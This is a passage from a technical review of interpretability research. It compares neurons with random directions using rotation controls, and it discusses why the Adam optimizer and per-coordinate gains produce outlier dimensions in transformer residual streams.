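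3. For each concept, they divided the area where the marked regions overlap the concept by the total area that either covers. This ratio is the *intersection over union*.
4. If the best ratio was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts it detects.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a concept covers 2 per cent of the image area. A unit whose marked regions fell at random would score about 0.004, and a unit would reach 0.04 if about a fifth of its marked area landed on the concept. A "detector" therefore responds to its concept much more than chance predicts, but it may respond to many other things too. Changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

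In the rotation test, Bau and colleagues used the 256 units of conv5, the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They drew a matrix Q uniformly from SO(256) and multiplied the activation vector at each position by it. Each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units, in which the largest single weight is typically only about 0.19. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. The count fell as they gradually increased the rotation.

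The rotation preserved all the information and removed only the alignment between concepts and axes, which supports the second hypothesis. A fifth of the detectors remained, so random directions sometimes match a concept too.

The two studies disagree mainly because one used a stricter test. Szegedy and colleagues accepted any property that a viewer could find in a few top images. Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept named in advance, measured over the whole collection, and counted each concept once. A random direction can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, its top images might all show kitchens, while the marked regions cover a stove in one picture and a window in the next. The studies also focused on different layers, with Szegedy and colleagues looking at a network's last layer of features and Bau and colleagues rotating a convolutional layer.

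A unit that tracks something missing from Broden's fixed list of concepts scores nothing. When Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels for interpretable units, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in conv5, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels, because Broden has few suitable labels for what those units detect. The 80 per cent drop is therefore a drop in alignment with Broden's concepts, and not necessarily in meaning.

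### Removing the activation function

If an elementwise function causes the alignment, networks without one should not lose detectors under rotation. Godfrey and colleagues, whose intertwiner groups describe which matrices can pass through such a function, tested this prediction with the same scoring method and the same gradual rotations. They compared three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

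- **ResNet-50**, which adds each block's output to a running sum, much as a transformer does, but then applies ReLU to the sum.
- **A modified ResNet-50**, which they trained themselves without the ReLU on the sum. It classified 76.1 per cent of images correctly.
- **ConvNeXt**, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of units that detected a concept fell as the rotation increased. In the modified version it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose.

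The first two results fit the prediction. The third does not quite fit, because symmetry implies that native axes should be about as interpretable as random ones, not less. Inside the residual blocks of the modified ResNet-50, the share of detectors also tended to rise with rotation, which surprised Godfrey and colleagues. Training can evidently make native axes more or less interpretable than random directions.

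The comparison also calls for caution because the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer detectors in any basis, so their counts had less room to drop. In addition, Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves but downloaded the other two networks already trained, so the modified and ordinary ResNet-50s differed in more than the ReLU. Given these results, the activation function is the most likely cause of the drop in ResNet-50, but three networks are too few to establish a general rule.

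*The Spotlight Resonance Method* tests cause and effect more directly by using activation functions designed to single out directions other than the native axes. After training, the activations clustered around these new directions and not around the native ones. This separates the effect of the activation function from that of the coordinates in which the computer stores the numbers. However, the test does not measure whether people can interpret these directions.

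### Better than random is a low bar

Even if neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, other directions can be easier still. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. For each direction, participants saw two sequences of images, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

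Principal components rotate with the activations, so PCA finds the same directions however the coordinates are rotated. In AlexNet, it found directions whose images people could follow more easily than those of the neurons, even though conv5 neurons matched concepts much better than random directions did. The two studies measured different things, and a smooth progression of images need not correspond to any concept in Broden.

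*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) provides similar evidence from a ResNet-50 trained on small images. Its directions came from clustering activation vectors. The images that most strongly activated these directions looked more coherent to a human observer than the images that most strongly activated the network's neurons. This is again a judgement of top images, so it is weaker evidence than a count of matched concepts.

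### Scoring explanations of language-model neurons

Language has no equivalent of Broden's pixel labels, and a large model has too many neurons for people to examine one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the examination in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read text excerpts along with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

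Researchers used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and scored the explanations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), only about 1,000 neurons (0.33 per cent) scored 0.8 or higher. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple explanation or that GPT-4 missed it, so the low scores alone cannot show whether neurons are harder to interpret than other directions.

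Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the search starts from a random direction, generates an explanation, adjusts the direction so that its activations correlate better with the predictions, and repeats. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons, so GPT-4 can explain some directions in that layer far better than a typical neuron. But the search optimises each direction for this score, so 0.718 does not show how well GPT-4 can explain ordinary random directions.

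A 2023 post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, added that baseline. It applied the OpenAI method to Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, using 40 to 150 directions of each kind. In an MLP layer, directions learned by sparse coding, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Principal components did no better than neurons overall, although the first 30 or so of the 2,048 were highly interpretable. The post concludes that the model's features are "only weakly anchored to the neuron basis".

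The same experiment exposed a weakness in the scoring. In the residual stream, where the architecture hardly distinguishes the axes, native coordinates strongly outscored random directions and even outscored MLP neurons. The scoring used a mix of top-activating and random text fragments. Many residual coordinates stayed high throughout a fragment, such as one consisting mostly of numbers, so an explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to distinguish the top-activating fragments from the random ones.

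Suppose a coordinate takes the values 8, 10 and 12 in a top fragment and 0, 1 and 2 in a random one. Predicting 10 for every token in the first fragment and 1 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.96 with the true values, though it explains none of the variation within either fragment. A high score on mixed fragments may therefore mean only that an explanation identifies a topic. In the post, the learned directions also scored higher than the native coordinates on each kind of fragment separately.

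### Tracing a grammatical rule through neurons

A correlation score measures how well people or models can describe a unit's activity, not whether the network's answer depends on that unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) test for this dependence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by searching for *circuits*, small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour.

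Their main task is subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and given "The parent", the reverse. Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" and not "has". The task uses four types of sentence, with 300 pairs of singular and plural versions for finding each circuit and 40 more for testing it.

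The quantity of interest, m, is the score the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fix every unit outside it at its average activation and measure m again. They also do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else free. Write m(model) for the intact model, m(circuit) for the circuit working alone, m(rest) for everything except the circuit, and m(∅) for the model with all the units fixed. Then

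faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(model) − m(∅)],

completeness = [m(rest) − m(∅)] / [m(model) − m(∅)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it. If m is 4 for the intact model, 0 for the fully fixed model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the rest of the model, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

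#### Choosing the units

A circuit consists of the units with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how much each unit contributes to m. The researchers first used *integrated gradients*, which averages a unit's effect on m over several steps between its activations for the singular and plural sentences. They then switched to *RelP*, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of m in a simplified copy of the model. The copy replaces nonlinear steps with multiplication by constants, so one backward pass is enough. The tests of faithfulness and completeness always use the original model.

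Circuits found with integrated gradients were about 100 times smaller when built from MLP activations (neurons) than when built from the coordinates of MLP outputs, the vectors that MLP blocks add to the residual stream. The neuron circuits were smaller even though Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons to choose from at each token position and only 131,072 output coordinates.

Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Using RelP closed that gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Neuron circuits were also much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers chose the units without matched pairs of sentences.

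Earlier comparisons used MLP outputs to represent the model's own units. Arora and colleagues argue that this made neurons look worse than they are, because the elementwise function singles out the axes of the activations but not those of the outputs. Using neurons also avoids a problem with sparse autoencoders, which reproduce activations only approximately and leave an error that may be part of the circuit.

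#### What a rotation control would add

The comparison between activations and outputs supports this explanation, but it is not a rotation control because the output matrix W_out maps each block's 14,336 neurons to 4,096 coordinates. This changes the number of axes and generally the lengths and angles too. A rotation control would multiply the neuron activations by a random orthogonal matrix Q, choose the rotated coordinates with the highest scores and fix the others at their averages. It would then multiply by Qᵀ before applying the output matrix. The original and rotated bases would have the same number of axes and contain the same information.

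Some of the outcome follows from the algebra. Let Δh be the difference between a block's activation vectors for the two sentences, and g the gradient of m with respect to those activations. The RelP scores of the block's neurons add up to Δhᵀg. This is an inner product, so a rotation does not change it. Moving to the outputs does not change it either. The difference between the outputs is W_outΔh, and if g_out is the gradient with respect to them, then g = W_outᵀg_out and

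(W_outΔh)ᵀg_out = ΔhᵀW_outᵀg_out = Δhᵀg.

The scores therefore add up to the same total for neurons, rotated neurons and output coordinates, and the bases can differ only in how that total is distributed. With integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues found that scores varied more across neurons than across the other coordinates they examined, with more extreme values, so fewer neurons were needed to reach the same total effect. A random rotation would probably spread the contributions of a few strong neurons over many coordinates, just as it spreads a vector that lies along one axis. But positive and negative scores can cancel, so the algebra does not determine how large the rotated circuit would be.

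### A small circuit can still be hard to read

Many neurons in the agreement circuits respond to several things. Neurons in Llama's gated MLP can have positive or negative activations, and each sign can have its own meaning. One neuron in layer 19 is negative on English plural subjects such as "they" and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another, in layer 30, is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names with "and", and negative on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Grammatical number may connect some of these responses, but neither neuron has a simple description.

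Automatic descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Llama model 10,000 addition problems, with both numbers between 0 and 99. For every last digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution score clearly separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. The existing descriptions of these neurons generally mentioned numbers or dates but not the last digit. A neuron associated with sums ending in 7, for instance, had a description about years in US presidential history.

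Other neurons had roles that were easier to confirm. When the model answered "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

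The neurons in this example are meaningful in the sense that changing them predictably changes the answer. But the researchers chose them by hand from a much larger set, partly because their descriptions made sense, so they are not a fair sample of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections than neurons, and in the agreement task a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

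*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses rotations to separate the meanings that one neuron combines, working with the neuron's weights, not its activations. These weights form vectors in the space of the residual stream, where comparing a vector with the model's vocabulary gives a score for every token. The paper's method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that give these scores high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens stand out sharply. Each direction it finds is called a *vocabulary channel*, and one neuron can have several.

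In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, removing one of a neuron's channels selectively stopped the neuron from responding to the corresponding inputs or from promoting a particular concept. In direct comparisons, descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as descriptions based on its activations. Splitting a neuron into channels does not mix different neurons together, as a rotation control on the activations would, so these results leave open how neurons compare with random directions. They do give causal evidence that a single neuron can have several separable meanings.

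## Why do some residual-stream coordinates stand out after training?

Nothing in a transformer's architecture makes one residual coordinate special, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. Yet in large language models, a few coordinates, called *outlier dimensions*, take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate.

Coordinates that stand out are surprising because a random direction in a high-dimensional space has no dominant coordinate. If training placed features without regard to the axes of an n-dimensional stream, a feature would contribute only about 1/√n of its length to a typical coordinate, or 2.8 per cent when n is 1,280. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for what breaks the symmetry by ruling out candidates.

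### The kurtosis test

The experiment used a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. An outlier was any value above 6 or below −6. Across 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier.

Such a count depends on the threshold, so they also wanted a measure that doesn't need one. Suppose a token's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where the xᵢ are feature strengths and each Wᵢ is a random direction of length 1. The coordinates of Wᵢ then behave like independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. Coordinate j of the activation vector is a weighted sum of such numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with variance (x₁² + x₂² + …)/n for every j. The n coordinates should therefore look like n draws from one Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3.

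In the trained model, the average kurtosis over many tokens was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same vectors, the average dropped to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails therefore came from how the activations were oriented relative to the native axes.

A kurtosis of 3 would not have ruled out features aligned with the axes. If every coordinate carried exactly one feature and the strengths of these features followed a Gaussian distribution, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, and sparse features along the axes produce heavy tails. The test also depends only on the size of the values, so a coordinate with huge values raises the kurtosis whether or not it represents a concept, while one that tracks a concept with values of ordinary size does not.

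Kurtosis scores are also hard to compare between streams of different widths, because the highest possible score grows with the width. For a vector with n coordinates, the highest score is about n − 2, which occurs when only one coordinate is non-zero.

### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a form of RMSNorm that skips the mean subtraction and uses a single gain for the whole vector. It performed as well as the original model, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

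Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 1.23 as 1,000, so the smaller number is lost. A network might therefore do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates.

If the trained model depended on this separation, rotating the model should increase its loss. The model with a single gain can be rotated exactly, so Elhage and colleagues multiplied each of its weight matrices by a random orthogonal matrix or its transpose. The loss, originally about 3.02 nats, changed by much less than it does between models trained from different random seeds. Training had therefore favoured the native coordinates, but the finished network worked almost equally well in any others.

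Rounding could still matter during training, because gradients also vary greatly in size. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its blocks shared one set of coordinates and the stream had another. The other used a different rotation each time a block took input from the stream or added output to it. Both models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

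In the model with one shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared once the activations were rotated into the blocks' coordinates, with tails as heavy as in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, the tails in the blocks' coordinates were small and occurred mostly in early layers. Large outliers thus appeared along the axes of the weight matrices, and only when all the blocks shared those axes. If rounding in the stream were the cause, they should have appeared along the stream's own axes.

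Elhage and colleagues concluded that the most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train language models, but they did not claim to have proved it.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Let w be a vector of all the weights in a network, L(w) the loss and g the gradient of L at w. Gradient descent replaces w with w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. If we describe the weights in rotated coordinates, w becomes Rw for some orthogonal matrix R, and by the chain rule the gradient becomes Rg. The new weights are then

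Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg),

which is the original result in the rotated coordinates. Gradient descent is therefore *equivariant*. Adding momentum, which replaces g with a weighted sum of past gradients, does not change this, because the sum rotates in the same way.

Rotating the residual stream means applying one orthogonal matrix Q to every row of the matrices that take input from the stream and to every column of the matrices that write to it. This applies a rotation R to the network's weights w and leaves the loss unchanged. If two runs of gradient descent start from w and Rw and use the same data, they remain rotated copies of each other. Networks usually start from random Gaussian weights, so w and Rw are equally likely starting points. All orientations of the stream are therefore equally likely after training, and the expected kurtosis is about 3. The argument fails if each coordinate has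 its own gain, because a rotation would mix the gains.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)(g ⊙ g)

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the square root and division also act on each entry separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the averages change, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero.

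The squaring breaks equivariance because Q(g ⊙ g) is generally not equal to (Qg) ⊙ (Qg). On the first step, the corrected averages are g and g ⊙ g, so if ε is negligible, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by η, whatever the size of its gradient. For the gradient (3, 1), the step is −η(1, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.414, 2.828), but Adam's step is again −η(1, 1). In the original coordinates, this second step is −η(1.414, 0), which is along an axis rather than diagonal, although the loss is the same.

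Signed permutations are an exception. Adam is equivariant under them, as Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, because reordering the gradient entries commutes with squaring them, and squaring removes the signs.

This explains how Adam can make the axes special, but not why a few coordinates become so large. Some evidence suggests that Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update contributes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grew more slowly in a 130-million-parameter model when ε was 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every update by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent with momentum. But lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 also slowed the growth, even though this leaves Adam just as dependent on the axes. The size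 of the outliers must therefore depend on more than the missing symmetry.

### Training without Adam

If Adam causes the outliers, they should not appear under an equivariant optimizer. In a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with momentum SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so it is not a practical replacement. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make activations easier to store at low precision, cites the difference in kurtosis as evidence that the optimizer causes extreme activations.

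Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tried to keep Adam's speed while separating it from the native axes. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient g of a set of weights as usual.
2. It multiplies g by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which stays fixed throughout training.
3. It updates Adam's two averages from Qg and calculates Adam's step.
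4. It multiplies the step by Qᵀ and applies it to the stored weights.

OrthoAdam is not equivariant, because it still depends on a set of axes. These axes are randomly oriented relative to the native ones and differ between sets of weights. The effect is similar to the independent rotations in the experiment by Elhage and colleagues, but Kaul and colleagues changed the optimizer instead of the network.

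Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, and also varied the normalisation and the softmax function in the attention heads. Ordinary softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, even if no token is relevant. In that case, the head often puts most of its weight on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that a head can attend to almost nothing.

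| Optimizer | RMSNorm gain | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | Modified | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Single | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
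| OrthoAdam | Single | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

RMSProp also produced outliers. Like Adam, it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The two SGD models had almost no outliers, though they trained for eight times as many steps as the others. OrthoAdam removed the outliers at nearly the same perplexity as Adam. In a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, combining OrthoAdam with modified softmax reduced the kurtosis for tokens after the first from 351.9 to 3.0 without worsening perplexity.

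The last two rows of the table show that the optimizer is not the only cause of the outliers. Separate gains for each coordinate brought them back, which fits the derivation above. One can fold the gains into the next weights after training, but during training they act on the native coordinates.

The effect of ordinary softmax is harder to explain, since softmax acts on attention scores, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates for the stream. Part of the answer is that the kurtosis comes from both outlier dimensions, which are large for most tokens, and *massive activations*. These are even more extreme but occur on only a few tokens, often the first, and tend to accompany attention sinks. In a longer run of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 for later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 for the first token.

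Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier dimensions are unrelated and need separate remedies. Their results for a Llama-style model of the same size fit this conclusion less well. With ordinary softmax, the kurtosis for later tokens was 170.0 under Adam and 169.5 under OrthoAdam. With modified softmax, it was 181.2 under Adam but only 6.9 under OrthoAdam. In that model, either ordinary softmax or Adam alone seems to have been enough to maintain the outliers.

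### Does Adam work better in the native coordinates?

Even if Adam's use of the axes causes outliers as a side effect, it might also speed up training. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, used the same procedure as OrthoAdam to measure how rotations affect training speed. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16 per cent for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96 per cent for an image transformer, but barely slowed it for ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. In the rotated GPT-2, the averages of the squared gradients were more alike across weights, so Adam had less variation to adapt to.

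This is consistent with the finding that transformers train equally well with random rotations around the stream, because rotating all the weights together mixes weights from different layers, which a rotation of the stream never does. Zhang and colleagues also tried narrower rotations. Mixing only weights that lead into the same unit did no harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Mixing weights that come from the same unit was somewhat worse, and mixing all the weights of a layer was worse still.

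Rotating the stream mixes the weights leading into each unit in the matrices that take input from the stream, and the weights coming from each unit in the matrices that write to it. The first kind of mixing doesn't hurt Adam's performance and the second hurts it only modestly, so Adam's advantage in the native coordinates must come mostly from other parts of the weights. Adam can also work better in other coordinates than in the native ones. GPT-2 trained faster when Zhang and colleagues rotated each weight matrix to match the main directions of its recent gradients.

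### Which optimizers are equivariant?

Singh gives a general criterion, though for a different symmetry. If a loss depends on two matrices U and V only through the product UVᵀ, then replacing them with UQ and VQ, for any orthogonal matrix Q, leaves the loss unchanged. The query and key weights of an attention head without rotary position embeddings have this symmetry.

For an optimizer that uses only the current gradient matrix G, Singh shows that the updates respect this symmetry exactly when they have the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any function from matrices to matrices. This form is sufficient because rotating U and V turns G into GQ, and (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, so the update becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ and rotates with the weights.

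Muon, a newer optimizer, is equivariant, meaning that rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. It factors the gradient as AΣBᵀ, where A and B have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values. It discards Σ and uses ABᵀ as the update. Rotating the gradient changes only B, so the update rotates too. In practice, Muon applies this step to a running average of gradients and uses an approximation that is also equivariant. Shampoo, which rescales the gradient as a whole matrix rather than entry by entry, is equivariant as well, but Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor are not.

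To test this, Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two transformers in each pair computed the same function at the start and trained on the same data in the same order, but one had randomly rotated queries and keys. For comparison, Singh also trained pairs in which one transformer differed from the other only by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷, to see how much tiny numerical differences alone would make the two diverge.

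With Adam, the rotated twins differed about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed twins after a single update. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 per cent, so they had learned different attention patterns, not rotated versions of the same one. With SGD, the rotated twins moved no further apart than the perturbed ones. With Muon, the rotated twins separated later, but the perturbed twins separated just as much, which suggests that numerical instability was the cause.

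These rotations act inside a head and do not change the residual stream, so the experiment is not direct evidence about outlier dimensions. But the same algebra applies to the stream. Rotating it multiplies the gradient of each weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix on one side, and Muon's update rotates the same way, whichever side that is. A model trained entirely with Muon, and without separate gains, should therefore have no outlier dimensions.

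### Outliers in models trained with Muon

This prediction matters in practice because developers now use Muon to train production-scale language models (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*). *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The benchmark score in the table is an average over ten tests.

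| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon for all weights | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus an embedding projection | 703.23 | 40.0 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus a single RMSNorm gain | 66.69 | 41.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 | 41.4 |

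Most of the outliers remained when Muon replaced Adam in the usual way, with Adam still training the embeddings. The embeddings are the first vectors in the stream, so if Adam favours certain coordinates there, the effect reaches every later block. Training the embeddings with Muon as well reduced the excess kurtosis to 361, but each coordinate still had its own gain. Using a single gain for all coordinates and adding an embedding projection removed the outliers almost completely. The projection is a learned matrix between the embeddings and the rest of the network, and it can spread large values over many coordinates.

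Like Kaul and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that neither changing the optimizer nor changing the normalisation was enough to prevent outliers. Their results differ on softmax. Park and colleagues' final model used ordinary softmax and still had attention sinks, but it had no outliers even after training on a trillion tokens. Attention sinks therefore do not always produce outliers, and the high kurtosis that Kaul and colleagues found with ordinary softmax must depend on something else that differed between the two set-ups.

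Equivariance does not reliably predict outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median one just before the final layer. Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo, which is equivariant by Singh's criterion, had the highest, above Adam. Higher learning rates increased the ratio for every optimizer. The models used RMSNorm, which usually has a separate gain for each coordinate, so the rest of the training set-up may not have been equivariant. That would allow outliers to form under Shampoo, but it does not explain why the ratio was higher than under Adam.

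*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) uses both Adam and Muon to adapt existing models to particular tasks. It reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks but describes the differences between the optimizers as small.

### Do the outliers have a function?

Even if outlier dimensions are a by-product of the optimizer, the network could still use them. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for a function for these dimensions in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value was among the most extreme 1 per cent of all values in the layer. This definition is stricter than requiring a coordinate to exceed a threshold once, and it selected between 4 and 38 of each model's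 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

Setting these coordinates to zero often made predictions considerably less accurate. Pythia-12B predicted the next token correctly in 43.0 per cent of passages, but in 34.3 per cent when its 36 outlier dimensions were set to zero. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

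Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia also predicted more different tokens, 11,116 instead of 7,504. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those 36 dimensions, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015. The outlier dimensions therefore push the model towards common words, a sensible default when the context gives little guidance.

The outlier dimensions raise the scores of common words in almost every context. When Pythia predicted "States", they still raised the score for "the", by about as much as they raise the scores of the common words they favour, on average, when the model predicts those words. The other 5,084 coordinates had to raise the score for "States" even more. The outlier dimensions therefore act like a constant added to the scores of common words.

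This function is not universal. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing them from Stable-12B did great damage, but they did not favour common words in that model. Macocco and colleagues conclude that many models develop this mechanism but that it is not necessary.

Versions of Pythia saved during training show that the model learned to favour common words before it used outlier dimensions to do so. After 500 steps, it already predicted common words too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing that dimension did not affect accuracy. More outlier dimensions appeared after about 3,000 steps, and by step 16,000, removing them reduced accuracy from 37.6 to 34.3 per cent.

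Researchers have proposed other functions for these outliers. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), earlier work found that massive activations act as constant bias terms and that the model collapses without them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers control the scale of other activations. Normalisation divides a vector by its length, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. Models trained with Adam had much smaller activations when they had a built-in way to do this rescaling. So Adam alone is not enough to produce very large outliers if the network can rescale activations in another way.

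None of these functions requires the large values to lie along an axis. A constant increase in the logit for "the" depends on an inner product with that word's direction in the unembedding matrix, and rescaling depends on the length of the activation vector. If Pythia's stream were rotated and its weights edited to match, the model would still favour common words to the same degree, but this preference would no longer depend on a small set of coordinates.

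The large component may therefore have a function even if its concentration on a few coordinates is a by-product of training. The removal experiments show that some models rely on a large component in a particular direction. The training experiments show that this direction need not coincide with a few coordinates, since models without outliers perform about equally well. Most plausibly, networks use a large, nearly constant component, and Adam and the separate gains tend to place it on a few axes. *S2D* goes further, arguing that the directions carry meaning but their extreme magnitudes are mostly unnecessary.

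One could test this account by applying the method of Macocco and colleagues to a model without outliers, such as the one trained by Park and colleagues. The average activation vector in the last layer would be a natural candidate for the constant component. If removing that direction made the model's predictions less accurate and more varied, the push towards common words would not depend on outlier dimensions. If removing it had no such effect, the model would have to favour common words by some other means, as Pythia did early in training.

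## Do residual-stream coordinates carry meaning that a rotation destroys?

A coordinate with extreme values does not necessarily track any property of the text. Pythia's outlier dimensions, for example, raise the scores of common words in almost every context. Other large coordinates may be more selective. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim select coordinates by their size and describe them as detectors of numerical patterns, symbols or the vocabulary of particular fields.

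But random directions can respond to numbers too, so such claims need a rotation control. De Varda and colleagues ran one on the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters each. Three of the models are Mamba models, which carry information between tokens without attention.

### Matching one axis at a time

The target units were coordinates of other models, voxels (small volumes of brain tissue in a scan) and linguistic properties. De Varda and colleagues proceeded as follows:

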